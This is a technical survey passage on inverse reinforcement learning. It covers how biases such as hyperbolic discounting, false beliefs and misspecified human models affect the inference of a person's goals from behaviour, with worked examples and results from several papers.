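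A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. The first algorithm assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise of unknown strength. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to $R$ being less than 1, meaning that the task isn't worth the work to her. An assistant that acted on this estimate would help Alice relax. When she finishes the task on day nine, the estimate jumps back to roughly what it was before day one. Under this model, only a person whose choices are mostly noise would wait eight days and then do the task, and noise provides no evidence about $R$.

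The second algorithm also allows for the possibility that Alice is a *hyperbolic discounter*. In the usual form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward $t$ days away counts for $1/(1+kt)$ of its full value, so its value drops steeply over the first few days and slowly after that. This can lead to procrastination. Suppose that $k = 1$ and a reward of 2.5 arrives the day after she does the work, and ignore the tiny penalty. Working today is then worth $-1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25$ to her, while the prospect of working tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 2.5/3 \approx 0.33$, so she waits. The same calculation applies each day until day nine, the last day, when she works because 0.25 is better than nothing. She delays this long even though the reward is worth two and a half times the effort. The second algorithm never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task. Steinhardt and Evans note that the gap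 between the two algorithms would be larger with a longer deadline.

Knowing that someone discounts hyperbolically isn't enough to predict how she will act. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership, for a reward of $-1$, then exercise, for $-16$, and then enjoy the benefits, for $30$. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she would rather not do it. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* one buys the membership and never uses it. A *sophisticated* one foresees that she wouldn't use it and doesn't buy it. All three have the same reward function, but an algorithm that modelled the sophisticated person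 as patient would infer that she doesn't think fitness is worth the effort.

Skalse and Abate also prove that having the right model of a person isn't enough to work out what she would do if she were patient. In nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length, some other reward function produces the same hyperbolic behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The only exceptions are cases where both kinds of discounting discount the first step into the future equally. This is the ambiguity described in the previous section, and it matters here because a helpful planner would usually plan more patiently than the person it is helping.

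### Wrong goals that predict well

Steinhardt and Evans argue that a badly wrong model can still predict behaviour well when people pursue long-term goals. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model with the right goal could be correct every day, but only if it also gets the details right. If it gets two days wrong, its accuracy is 98%, which is lower than that of the model with the wrong goal.

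One might expect the right goal to improve detailed predictions, since someone who studies for an exam studies differently from someone who likes studying. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they point to language modelling, where for a long time the models that best predicted the next word mostly treated language as a sequence, even though linguists describe sentences as having a tree structure. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100. This requires some idea of which predictions those are before the reward is known.

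### How far apart are two reward functions?

These examples don't show how wrong a model has to be before it causes serious errors. Since no model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, Skalse and Abate set out to answer this for IRL in general. They treat a behavioural model as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy, with the discount factor, the transition probabilities and $\beta$ built in. The demonstrator's real behaviour follows some other function $g$. If her true reward function is $R^*$, the researcher sees the policy $g(R^*)$, and with enough data his algorithm settles on a reward function $R_h$ that satisfies

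$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ, the model is misspecified, and the question is how far $R_h$ can be from $R^*$.

Since the numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor guide to how they rank policies, Skalse and Abate use the *STARC distance* (the name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison). For each reward function, take all the versions of it that potential shaping and next-state redistribution can produce, and pick the one with the smallest sum of squares. Scale it to length 1 and call the result $s(R)$. Then

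$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert.$$

The distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 exactly when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions, for which $s(R_1)$ and $s(R_2)$ are at right angles, are $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$ apart.

For a driver who chooses among the same three routes every day, standardising just means subtracting the average reward and rescaling. If the routes take 20, 22 and 30 minutes, the rewards of −20, −22 and −30 become proportional to 4, 2 and −6. Doubling all the rewards gives a distance of 0 from the original rewards. Swapping the rewards of the two fastest routes gives 0.19, and swapping those of the fastest and slowest gives 0.94.

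The distance between $R_h$ and $R^*$ also limits the harm that a wrong reward can do. If a planner switches policies because $R_h$ favours the switch, the demonstrator's loss, as a share of the gap between her best and worst possible returns, is at most a fixed multiple of that distance. Conversely, if the distance is large, some such switch would greatly reduce her return.

A behavioural model $f$ is *$\varepsilon$-robust* to $g$ if every reward function that the algorithm could settle on lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, whatever the true one is. The definition also requires that $f$ meet the same standard when it is correct, and that $g$ never produce a policy that $f$ rules out. According to Skalse and Abate, the Boltzmann model is $\varepsilon$-robust if and only if the demonstrator always acts as a Boltzmann agent would with a reward function within $\varepsilon$ of her own.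 Her mistakes can take any form, as long as they amount to pursuing a slightly different goal. The driver with the outdated map of the traffic lights does not meet this condition, because she acts as if she were pursuing the opposite of her goal.

The optimality model is less robust. When $\varepsilon$ is below some threshold, it isn't robust to any error, because two reward functions with the same best policy can still rank the other policies differently.

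### Three results on small errors

A demonstrator's choice probabilities may differ slightly from what the behavioural model predicts for her reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small this difference is, a continuous model cannot guarantee any distance below 1 between the inferred reward and the true one. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, as in the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models.

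The error arises because the person is nearly indifferent between the options. With $\beta = 1$, a driver who values one turn 0.01 more than the other takes it 50.25% of the time, and a driver who values it 0.01 less takes it 49.75% of the time. The two reward functions rank the turns in opposite orders, but the behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. A slight habit of turning right could hide that difference. Even without any bias, the researcher would need about 150,000 observations to establish that 50.25% is more than half.

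Skalse and Abate show that considering only reward functions above a certain size does not avoid this problem if all reward functions of some given size remain possible. For example, a driver can have large rewards and penalties on every road segment that nearly cancel out along every route, so that all routes are almost equally good.

How much this matters depends on why the behaviour is close to random. If the driver barely cares which way she goes, reversing her preference does her little harm, though the STARC distance treats it as the worst possible error because it ignores scale. But a driver with $\beta = 0.001$ and an advantage of 10 would also choose the better turn 50.25% of the time. Reversing her preference would do her a lot of harm, although her choices look like indifference.

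**A wrong discount factor.** Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions make any difference to what happens next. (A tiny error in the assumed transition probabilities has the same effect.)

The earlier trip shows how this happens. The driver can take a long route, whose three segments take 2, 1 and 4 minutes, or a direct road that takes 3. She takes the direct road. Her discount factor is 0.9, but the researcher assumes 0.89. Shaping with a potential of −1,000 on the second segment gives the long route rewards of −892, 999 and −4. With the researcher's discount factor, the long route returns $-892 + 0.89 \times 999 - 0.7921 \times 4 \approx -6.06$, which is worse than the direct road's −3, so this reward function fits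 her choice. With her own discount factor, the long route returns $-892 + 0.9 \times 999 - 0.81 \times 4 = 3.86$, which is better than −3. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor is enough to reverse the decision here, and a smaller error would do the same with a larger potential.

**A wrong temperature.** By contrast, a wrong value of $\beta$ changes only the scale of the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, behaviour that implies an advantage of 0.85 at $\beta = 1$ implies one of 8.5 at $\beta = 0.1$. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved this for $\beta$ and for the entropy weight $\alpha$ in the maximum-entropy model in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

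The result holds only if the demonstrator has the same $\beta$ everywhere. Suppose a driver concentrates on the highway, where her $\beta$ is 1, but not in town, where it is 0.1. A researcher who assumes a single value will conclude that a minute on the highway matters ten times as much to her as a minute in town. The same error can occur when a method combines several kinds of evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examines how $\beta$ affects the interpretation of feedback such as comparisons and approval. Earlier work often used one fixed value for every type of feedback.

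### Do the worst cases happen?

A single pair of reward functions is enough to violate $\varepsilon$-robustness, even if the model works well for all the others. In the discount example, the failure involved a reward function that penalises one road segment by 892 and rewards the next by 999. A researcher who only considers rewards based on minutes and tolls would never infer it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results. For example, if the true reward function is probably simple and the algorithm is biased towards simple ones, robustness over the simple ones is enough. The restricted set still has to contain the true reward function, and they warn that ensuring this isn't straightforward.

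Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for conditions under which small modelling errors cause only small errors in the inferred reward. They first show that small modelling errors can cause large ones. For any dataset of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the model in every state but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The demonstrator's action probabilities differ from the model's only in a very narrow range around each recorded action. A driver recorded steering at 12.4 degrees would need a preference for 12.4 that didn't extend to 12.3, and Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely.

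Their positive result concerns the parameters $\theta$ of the reward function. Write $\theta^*$ for the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the model's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \Big].$$

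The right-hand side uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving this divergence halves the bound on the error. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make her more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but they expect many natural biases to satisfy it.

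The bound allows large errors when the model is far from the person's actual behaviour. Suppose a driver's preferred turn is better by 0.85 and she takes the other one 70% of the time. The divergence between the model and her behaviour is only 0.34, but the inferred difference in reward is off by 1.7 and has the wrong sign.

Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best, which rules out the shaped rewards behind Skalse and Abate's result. Their bound is also loose. With five actions and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about nine times the largest possible reward. Skalse and Abate object that a single best-fitting reward function rarely exists in practice,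 that distance between parameters is a poor guide to how reward functions rank policies, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds.

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, errors in the inferred reward grew gradually as the model of the demonstrator became less accurate. They used three grid environments where an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a goal of unknown value. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were too impatient. In both cases, when the model differed only slightly from the demonstrator's behaviour, the error in the estimated value of the goal was also small.

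They then collected data from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the position of the pad, so the researchers could check the inferred position against the true one. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers fitted one policy to everyone's play by behavioural cloning and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the estimated position shrank smoothly. The smoothness is the informative result, because the error was bound to be small at the end, where the model and the demonstrator were the same. But with only one unknown number, the kind of ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's theorems could not arise.

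A wrong discount factor can even be useful if the aim is good behaviour and data are scarce. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an optimal demonstrator with discount factor $\gamma_0$ and a learner that uses a lower one, $\hat\gamma$, both to infer the reward and to plan with it. They bound the learner's loss, measured under the true reward and discount factor, by the sum of two terms:

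$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0 - \hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of observed choices, $|S|$ is the number of states, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ counts the policies that could be optimal with the learner's discount factor, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term reflects overfitting. A short-sighted learner has fewer policies to choose from, so it needs less data to pick one. The second term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor. If $\gamma_0$ is 0.9, lowering $\hat\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the factor in front of the square root from 200 to 50 times $R_{\max}$, while the second term rises from 0 to 5 times $R_{\max}$. With few observations, the reduction in the first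 term can outweigh the increase in the second. Xu and colleagues chose the discount factor by cross-validation in four tasks, and the results supported their analysis. This doesn't conflict with the discount theorem, because they measure how well the learner acts in the original environment, not how close the inferred reward is to the true one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) compares two assumptions about how people plan, using recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. A standard method assumed that people plan over the whole future. The new method combined several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, and mixed them differently depending on the situation. In episodes not used for training,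 the new method correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the street task, compared with 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% in the highway task, compared with 62.9%.

The rewards changed much less than the predictions. The two methods' rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 for the street and 0.86 for the highway, while separate training runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.88. Much of the difference could therefore be training noise. This fits the view of Hong and colleagues that inferred rewards can still be fairly accurate when the model is moderately wrong. It also fits Steinhardt and Evans's warning that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to the reward, especially since behavioural cloning predicted best, at 68.9% and 79.4%, without inferring a reward. The correlations compare the learned rewards only with each other, so both methods could share an error about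 what the participants wanted.

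## Can a person's biases and false beliefs be learned from behaviour?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a model of someone's mistakes can't be learned from her behaviour alone. This matters because a wrong model of her mistakes can lead to wrong conclusions about her goals.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

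Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything about how she pursues her goals, including her biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory. Her policy is then

$$\pi = p(R).$$

The researcher wants to recover $p$ and $R$ from the person's policy $\pi$. To set other difficulties aside, Mindermann and Armstrong assume that he knows the environment and all of $\pi$, so he can already predict everything she will do.

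Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. For example, a driver who takes the bridge every morning may love it and plan well, or hate it and plan so badly that she ends up on it every day. Watching her in other cities need not help, because a planner can be equally bad everywhere. An optimal demonstrator's reward is also ambiguous, but that ambiguity shrinks as the environments vary.

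An assistant can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, suppose two options are worth 1 and −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it tosses a coin, it gets 1 less on average than it would from the better option, which is half the largest possible loss of 2.

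### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Any finite set of data fits infinitely many theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. Perhaps a planner that fails every single morning is just too contrived. Mindermann and Armstrong test this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They consider three absurd explanations of a policy $\pi$:

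- The planner is *indifferent*: it returns $\pi$ whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. The driver wants nothing.
- The planner is *greedy*: it picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward $R_\pi$ is 1 for whatever the driver does and 0 for anything else. She never makes a mistake.
- The planner is *anti-greedy*: it picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is $-R_\pi$. Everything the driver does is a mistake.

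An assistant using the greedy explanation would copy the driver, including her mistakes, while one using the anti-greedy explanation would do anything except what she does.

All three are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be. A program that describes any planner and reward that fit her behaviour needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to output her policy. A program that outputs her policy needs only a few more lines to output one of the absurd explanations. For example, $R_\pi$ just checks whether an action matches the policy. So for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits,

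$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions.

The size of $c$ depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the driver's true biases and goals, while every other explanation takes a billion characters. Mindermann and Armstrong rule this out by requiring a *reasonable* language, meaning one that needs only short programs for the conversions in the proof. The conversions involve steps such as applying a planner to a reward, finding the largest number in a list, and putting a minus sign in front of something. Ordinary programming languages do all of this easily, but Mindermann and Armstrong rely on intuition for how small $c$ must be.

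The inequality is not quite enough to defeat the simplicity argument. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so even a 100-bit difference is decisive. If the shortest way to describe the driver's policy is to describe her real goals and biases, the absurd explanations are slightly longer and therefore far less probable. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore also need the sensible explanation to be considerably more complex than the policy itself, which they argue for but state as a conjecture.

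One argument concerns anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases has to specify the size of such effects in every situation. Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and between people, and one person's judgements can change after hearing an argument. An account that matches one set of judgements therefore contains information about the judge, which the policy of the person being judged doesn't supply. These are good reasons to expect a sensible explanation to be long, but they don't show that it is longer than the shortest description of everything a person would do.

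Reversing both the planner and the reward creates a problem that doesn't depend on the conjecture. If $(p, R)$ fits a person's behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. The two explanations differ by a couple of minus signs, and which one is shorter may depend on the language they are written in. Simplicity therefore gives no principled reason to prefer a person's goals to their exact opposites.

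The preprint of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) also considers other measures of simplicity. Counting running time does not necessarily penalise $R_\pi$. A greedy planner ordinarily has to run the whole policy once for each available action, but a planner that recognises this kind of reward can run it just once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three absurd pairs, but still allows mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

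### Normative assumptions

People do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't establish these beliefs. They call them *normative assumptions* and compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. It excludes the anti-greedy driver by stipulating that better actions are more likely.

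The theorem covers only what people do, so evidence about how they decide might reveal more. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* gives an example from poker. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls with a full house that only one possible hand would beat. She may want money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold that hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds it. These goals are opposites, but both fit her call. Seeing whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner would settle which goal she has. But if Alice is human, someone would have to work out which activity in her brain stands for "cards" and which for "Bob", and this is itself a matter of interpretation.

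Paul Christiano (2015) made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including her answers to every question anyone might ask her. The task was to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thought this problem remained wide open even with those resources.

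Christiano's reason is that predictive accuracy is the wrong target. A perfect model of a person can only reproduce what she would do. To do better, a program must discard some of her behaviour, and the model of her mistakes determines which parts. For Christiano, this error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." He doubts that it would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but expects them to fail for designing a city or running a company. His argument is a judgement rather than a proof, but the theorem supports its central point, because all the competing explanations predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

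### Choosing from a list of biases

In practice, researchers consider only a limited range of planners. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Their models vary in how much the person likes each option, what the person believes about the world, how random the person's choices are, and whether the person discounts hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounters are modelled as either naïve or sophisticated about their future choices. Bayesian inference then assigns a probability to each combination.

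Their examples take place in a small town with two identical donut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café but goes into the second donut shop on the way. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the first shop, which was closer. The model infers that either her choices are very random or she is a naïve discounter who slightly prefers the café but gave in to temptation. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second donut shop. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

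In a third example, someone goes to the donut shop twice and the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts. The full model gives a 0.59 probability that she prefers the café, because she took the route that avoids temptation on the day she went there.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements because an imaginary diner's true preferences can't be checked. Of 50 people who saw the third example, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is close to the model's 59%, but also consistent with an even split. In another test, people wrote their own explanations for the routes, and the three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the model and the people. The model seems to reflect some ordinary normative assumptions, as Evans and colleagues intended. These comparisons don't show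 whether those assumptions are correct, and Evans and colleagues call for tests that don't use human judgement as the standard.

### Learning the planner from data

A list of biases will always be incomplete. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to do without such a list by training a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once it imitates the demonstrator's planning, a researcher can hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the policy matches the demonstrator's behaviour.

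Because of Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, Shah and colleagues needed extra assumptions. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah explained that in the code this just meant using one network for all of them and relying on neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules. They then made one of two further assumptions:

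1. The researcher knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks. He trains the planner on those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
2. The demonstrator is close to optimal. He first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

It is hard to know what rewards real people assign to outcomes. Filan mentioned a trick from economics for this, paying participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so under expected utility theory they are worth exactly twice as much as one.

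Shah and colleagues simulated six demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids: one optimal, two hyperbolic discounters (naïve and sophisticated), one short-sighted, one overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one underconfident. They also made a noisy version of each. The table shows the reward a perfect planner earned by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the demonstrators in each group.

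| How the method models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87 | 47 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 |
| Planner learned with neither assumption | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 96 | 48 |

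Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the demonstrator was optimal or Boltzmann-rational. But without noise it did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Much of its advantage came from working with both noisy and noiseless demonstrators. It clearly helped account for bias in the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where learning the planner from known rewards scored about 99%, compared with 77% and 75% for assuming Boltzmann rationality.

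Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning the planner was smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1% and the planner learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. The table supports this conclusion for noiseless demonstrators but not for noisy ones, where the exact planner's wrong assumption lowered its score far more.

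The version with neither assumption supports Christiano's point about accuracy. It was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do when the walls moved, but its rewards were almost useless. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimality, so a researcher choosing between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the version with neither assumption.

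In the interview, Shah was more sympathetic to the Boltzmann model than he had been when he did this work. He said a useful model has to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher probability, and the Boltzmann model does both. He still expected it to lead to the wrong reward when people make systematic mistakes.

### How much a known bias can reveal

In their simulations, Chan and colleagues avoid the problem of approximate planning by giving the algorithm an exact model of each bias. This shows how much a perfect error model would help. They measure this by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing someone's policy reduces uncertainty about her reward.

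In some environments, a rational person's policy provably reveals nothing about her reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy reveals it completely. For example, a rational driver always takes the better turn, whatever its advantage, but a Boltzmann driver with $\beta = 1$ takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time when its advantage is 1, 2 or 3, respectively.

Systematic biases can help in the same way. In the driving simulation where only short-sighted drivers revealed whether they liked speed, the researcher started with four equally likely reward functions. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead taught him almost nothing, while watching one who planned three steps ahead reduced his uncertainty about as much as ruling out two of the four. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot.

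The algorithm could tolerate errors in the assumed strength of a bias and some errors in its type. When a demonstrator ignored everything beyond a certain number of steps, an algorithm that wrongly assumed steep discounting still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. However, the researcher must already know that the demonstrator is short-sighted, and these experiments don't show how to find that out.

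### False beliefs

A false belief can make a sensible action look like evidence of a different goal. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes she knew it was closed would infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk. They also describe someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. She may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pills, or want the side effects.

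Beliefs and preferences are hard to separate because behaviour depends on both. Suppose a person loses 1 unit of reward by walking to the café, values the coffee at $v$, and believes that the café is open with probability $q$. Going is worth $qv - 1$ to her. If a researcher infers from her choices that this equals 2, the coffee could be worth 3 to her if she is certain that the café is open, or 30 if she thinks there is only a 10% chance. Observing her in the same situation again won't separate $q$ from $v$. But if the researcher knows from another source how much she values the coffee, he can work out what she believes.

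Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use this idea to infer a person's beliefs about how her actions affect the world, which they call her *internal dynamics*. They assume that her behaviour is nearly optimal in the world as she imagines it. In the maximum-entropy model, they replace the true transition function with an unknown one, $T$:

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

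Here $i$ labels tasks whose rewards $R_i$ the researcher knows, and $V_i$ is the soft maximum of $Q_i$ over actions. The algorithm searches for the $T$ that makes her recorded actions most likely. With only one task, it could return a $T$ in which she believes every action takes her straight to the goal, which would explain anything she did. With several goals, a single $T$ has to explain her behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting $T$ to outcomes that some real action could produce.

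They tested the method on a simulated person in a 7-by-7 grid who had mixed up the direction buttons. Standard IRL, which assumes that she knows what the buttons do, failed to learn her reward, but IRL with the learned internal dynamics succeeded. A method that estimated reward and beliefs at the same time, without known rewards, beat random guessing but did much worse than their method.

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, with nine possible landing sites. The players often crashed, and the algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. A program then took each player's input, worked out where the lander would have gone in the slower game, and chose the action in the real game that came closest to that result. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. On a scale from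 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is good evidence that the inferred dynamics were useful, but weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs. Someone who knows exactly how fast the game runs but reacts slowly might play the same way, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified model even when they know the true one. The study also didn't test whether correcting for false beliefs helps infer a real person's goals, because the researchers already knew the players wanted to land between the flags.

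Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate reward and beliefs together without known rewards. To separate them, they add an assumption about how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are. Their algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \log \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the estimated reward and beliefs predict, and $\hat P$ is the demonstrator's estimated model of the world. The first term favours explanations that fit her actions. The second favours beliefs that fit what actually happened, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

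In a 5-by-5 grid, the demonstrator walked from one corner to the only goal, in the opposite corner. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the algorithm assigned high rewards to squares far from the goal and inferred that the demonstrator believed diagonal moves towards it were possible, though the grid didn't allow them. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 10, it placed the reward much closer to the goal and inferred that the demonstrator believed in fewer impossible moves.

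The demonstrator in this test had accurate beliefs, so a high $\lambda$ was the right assumption. In the case of the person outside the closed café, a high $\lambda$ would make the algorithm more likely to conclude that she knew it was closed. A low $\lambda$ would allow for her mistake but give the algorithm little basis for telling a false belief from an unusual preference. Wei and colleagues leave biased demonstrators to future work.

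### Demonstrators who are still learning

People's beliefs also change as they gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer when he sees a learner's actions but not the rewards she receives, under two assumptions about how she learns.

The weaker assumption is that she has *no regret*, meaning that the average reward she loses by not always taking the best action shrinks towards zero over time. If she faces the same choice every day, the observer can do nearly as well as she does by assuming that the only rewarding action is the one she took the day before. This is the reward from the greedy explanation above, so the observer is copying her with a day's delay. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that he can't count on learning much more. As with an optimal driver, her choices may show which road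 is faster but not by how much.

The stronger assumption is that she chooses according to the Boltzmann model, using her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the true values quickly enough. The observer can then work out how much better one action is than another by counting how often she takes each. Suppose a driver takes the worse turn on 70% of her first 100 mornings, then discovers her mistake and takes the better one 70% of the time. After 200 mornings, the two turns look equally good to the observer. After 10,000, she has taken the better turn 69.6% of the time, which with $\beta = 1$ implies an advantage of 0.83, close to the true 0.85. The guarantee doesn't cover a driver who never discovers her mistake.

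## Why is reward inference harder from images and other high-dimensional data?

Most of the demonstrators so far have moved around small grids or road maps, and researchers have usually given the method a list of features that might matter to the demonstrators. The Pittsburgh taxi model, for example, used 22. In a dashboard video of a drive, every frame contains thousands of pixel values, with no indication of which ones matter to the driver.

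Tucker and colleagues (2018) compared the state of an Atari game with that of a simulated humanoid robot, a hard case at the time. The robot's state has 376 numbers. After the usual preprocessing, the game's state consists of four 84-by-84 images, or 28,224 numbers. Programs that learn a game from its score need millions of frames. Collecting that many from people would be slow and very expensive, so a reward learner has to learn from far fewer.

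Game rewards are also often discontinuous. A one-pixel difference in a shot's path can decide whether it scores. Rewards in robot control usually change smoothly, for example with the distance to a goal, which makes them easier for a neural network to fit.

Reward inference is also harder when there are several equally good ways to act. Suppose good players dodge an obstacle by veering sharply left or sharply right. A network trained on both may give left and right similar rewards in the same position. Tucker and colleagues point out that the resulting policy wouldn't travel far in either direction and might hit the obstacle.

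Computing time is a separate problem, because the IRL fitting loop has to plan again before every reward update. If the only way to plan is to train a policy in a simulator, each update requires a full reinforcement-learning run. If each run took a day, 1,000 updates would take almost three years.

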